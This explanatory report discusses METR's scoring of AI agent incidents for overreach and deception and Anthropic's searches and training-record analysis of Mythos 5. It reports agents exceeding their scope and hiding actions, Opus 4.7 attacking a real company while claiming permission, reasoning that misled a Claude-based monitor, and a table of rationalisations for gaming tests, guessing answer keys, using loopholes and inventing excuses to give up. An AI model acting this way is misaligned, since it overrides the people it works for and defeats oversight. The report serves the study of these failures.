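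METR scores each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception measures the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five incidents involve both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

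Neither scale records why the agent acted. An agent that bypassed a restriction to finish its work sooner could get the same score as one that did so to gain access for later use. The overreach scale also requires a judgement about what the agent knew. Opus 4.7's attack would be hard to place on that scale, because the model knew the company was real but mostly said it had permission.

The deception score is better evidence of what an agent knew, since an agent that hides an action probably expects someone to object. A lack of deception is weaker evidence that the agent didn't know. Anthropic found no concealment in its four incidents, even though Mythos 5 had recognised early on that its plan would be wrong if the repository was real.

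The list isn't a representative sample. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included the 18 incidents that looked most interesting after a quick review. Another 21 incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three come from an OpenAI post. The last two came anonymously from either one or two companies. The large number from Anthropic may reflect how much it publishes rather than how its models behave. METR also left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour, and it can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

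Labelling adds further uncertainty because some public accounts contain very little information and METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to score incidents within each level. Seven of the incidents come from that model's own system card.

To look for similar incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That suggests such incidents were rare in the material searched, but the method could miss harmful actions that left no sign of internet access. It also relied on Claude to recognise Claude's misbehaviour, and reasoning like Mythos 5's had already misled another Claude-based monitor.

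Anthropic came closer to classifying causes when it reviewed records of training. It used language models to find episodes in which Mythos 5 recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then violated the constraint. The language models flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage of training. Anthropic grouped the flagged episodes by the argument that Mythos 5 had used.

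| Argument or behaviour | Share of flagged episodes |
|---|---|
| The tests won't check this | 42.1% |
| An invented excuse to give up | 18.6% |
| Guessing what the answer key contains | 15.5% |
| A loophole in the rules | 12.7% |
| Explaining away a failure | 10.5% |
| The environment isn't real | 0.5% |

Two other categories made up about 0.1% each. These figures describe what the model wrote, which may not reflect why it acted, and they depend on the tasks Anthropic chose for training. Anthropic is also unsure how closely these mild cases relate to the repository incident.

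The categories also cover quite different faults. Valuing task completion too highly could explain why Mythos 5 wouldn't stop in the repository incident, but not why a model would invent an excuse to give up. Researchers would need to re-run examples of each and find out what makes the behaviour stop before treating them as one problem.
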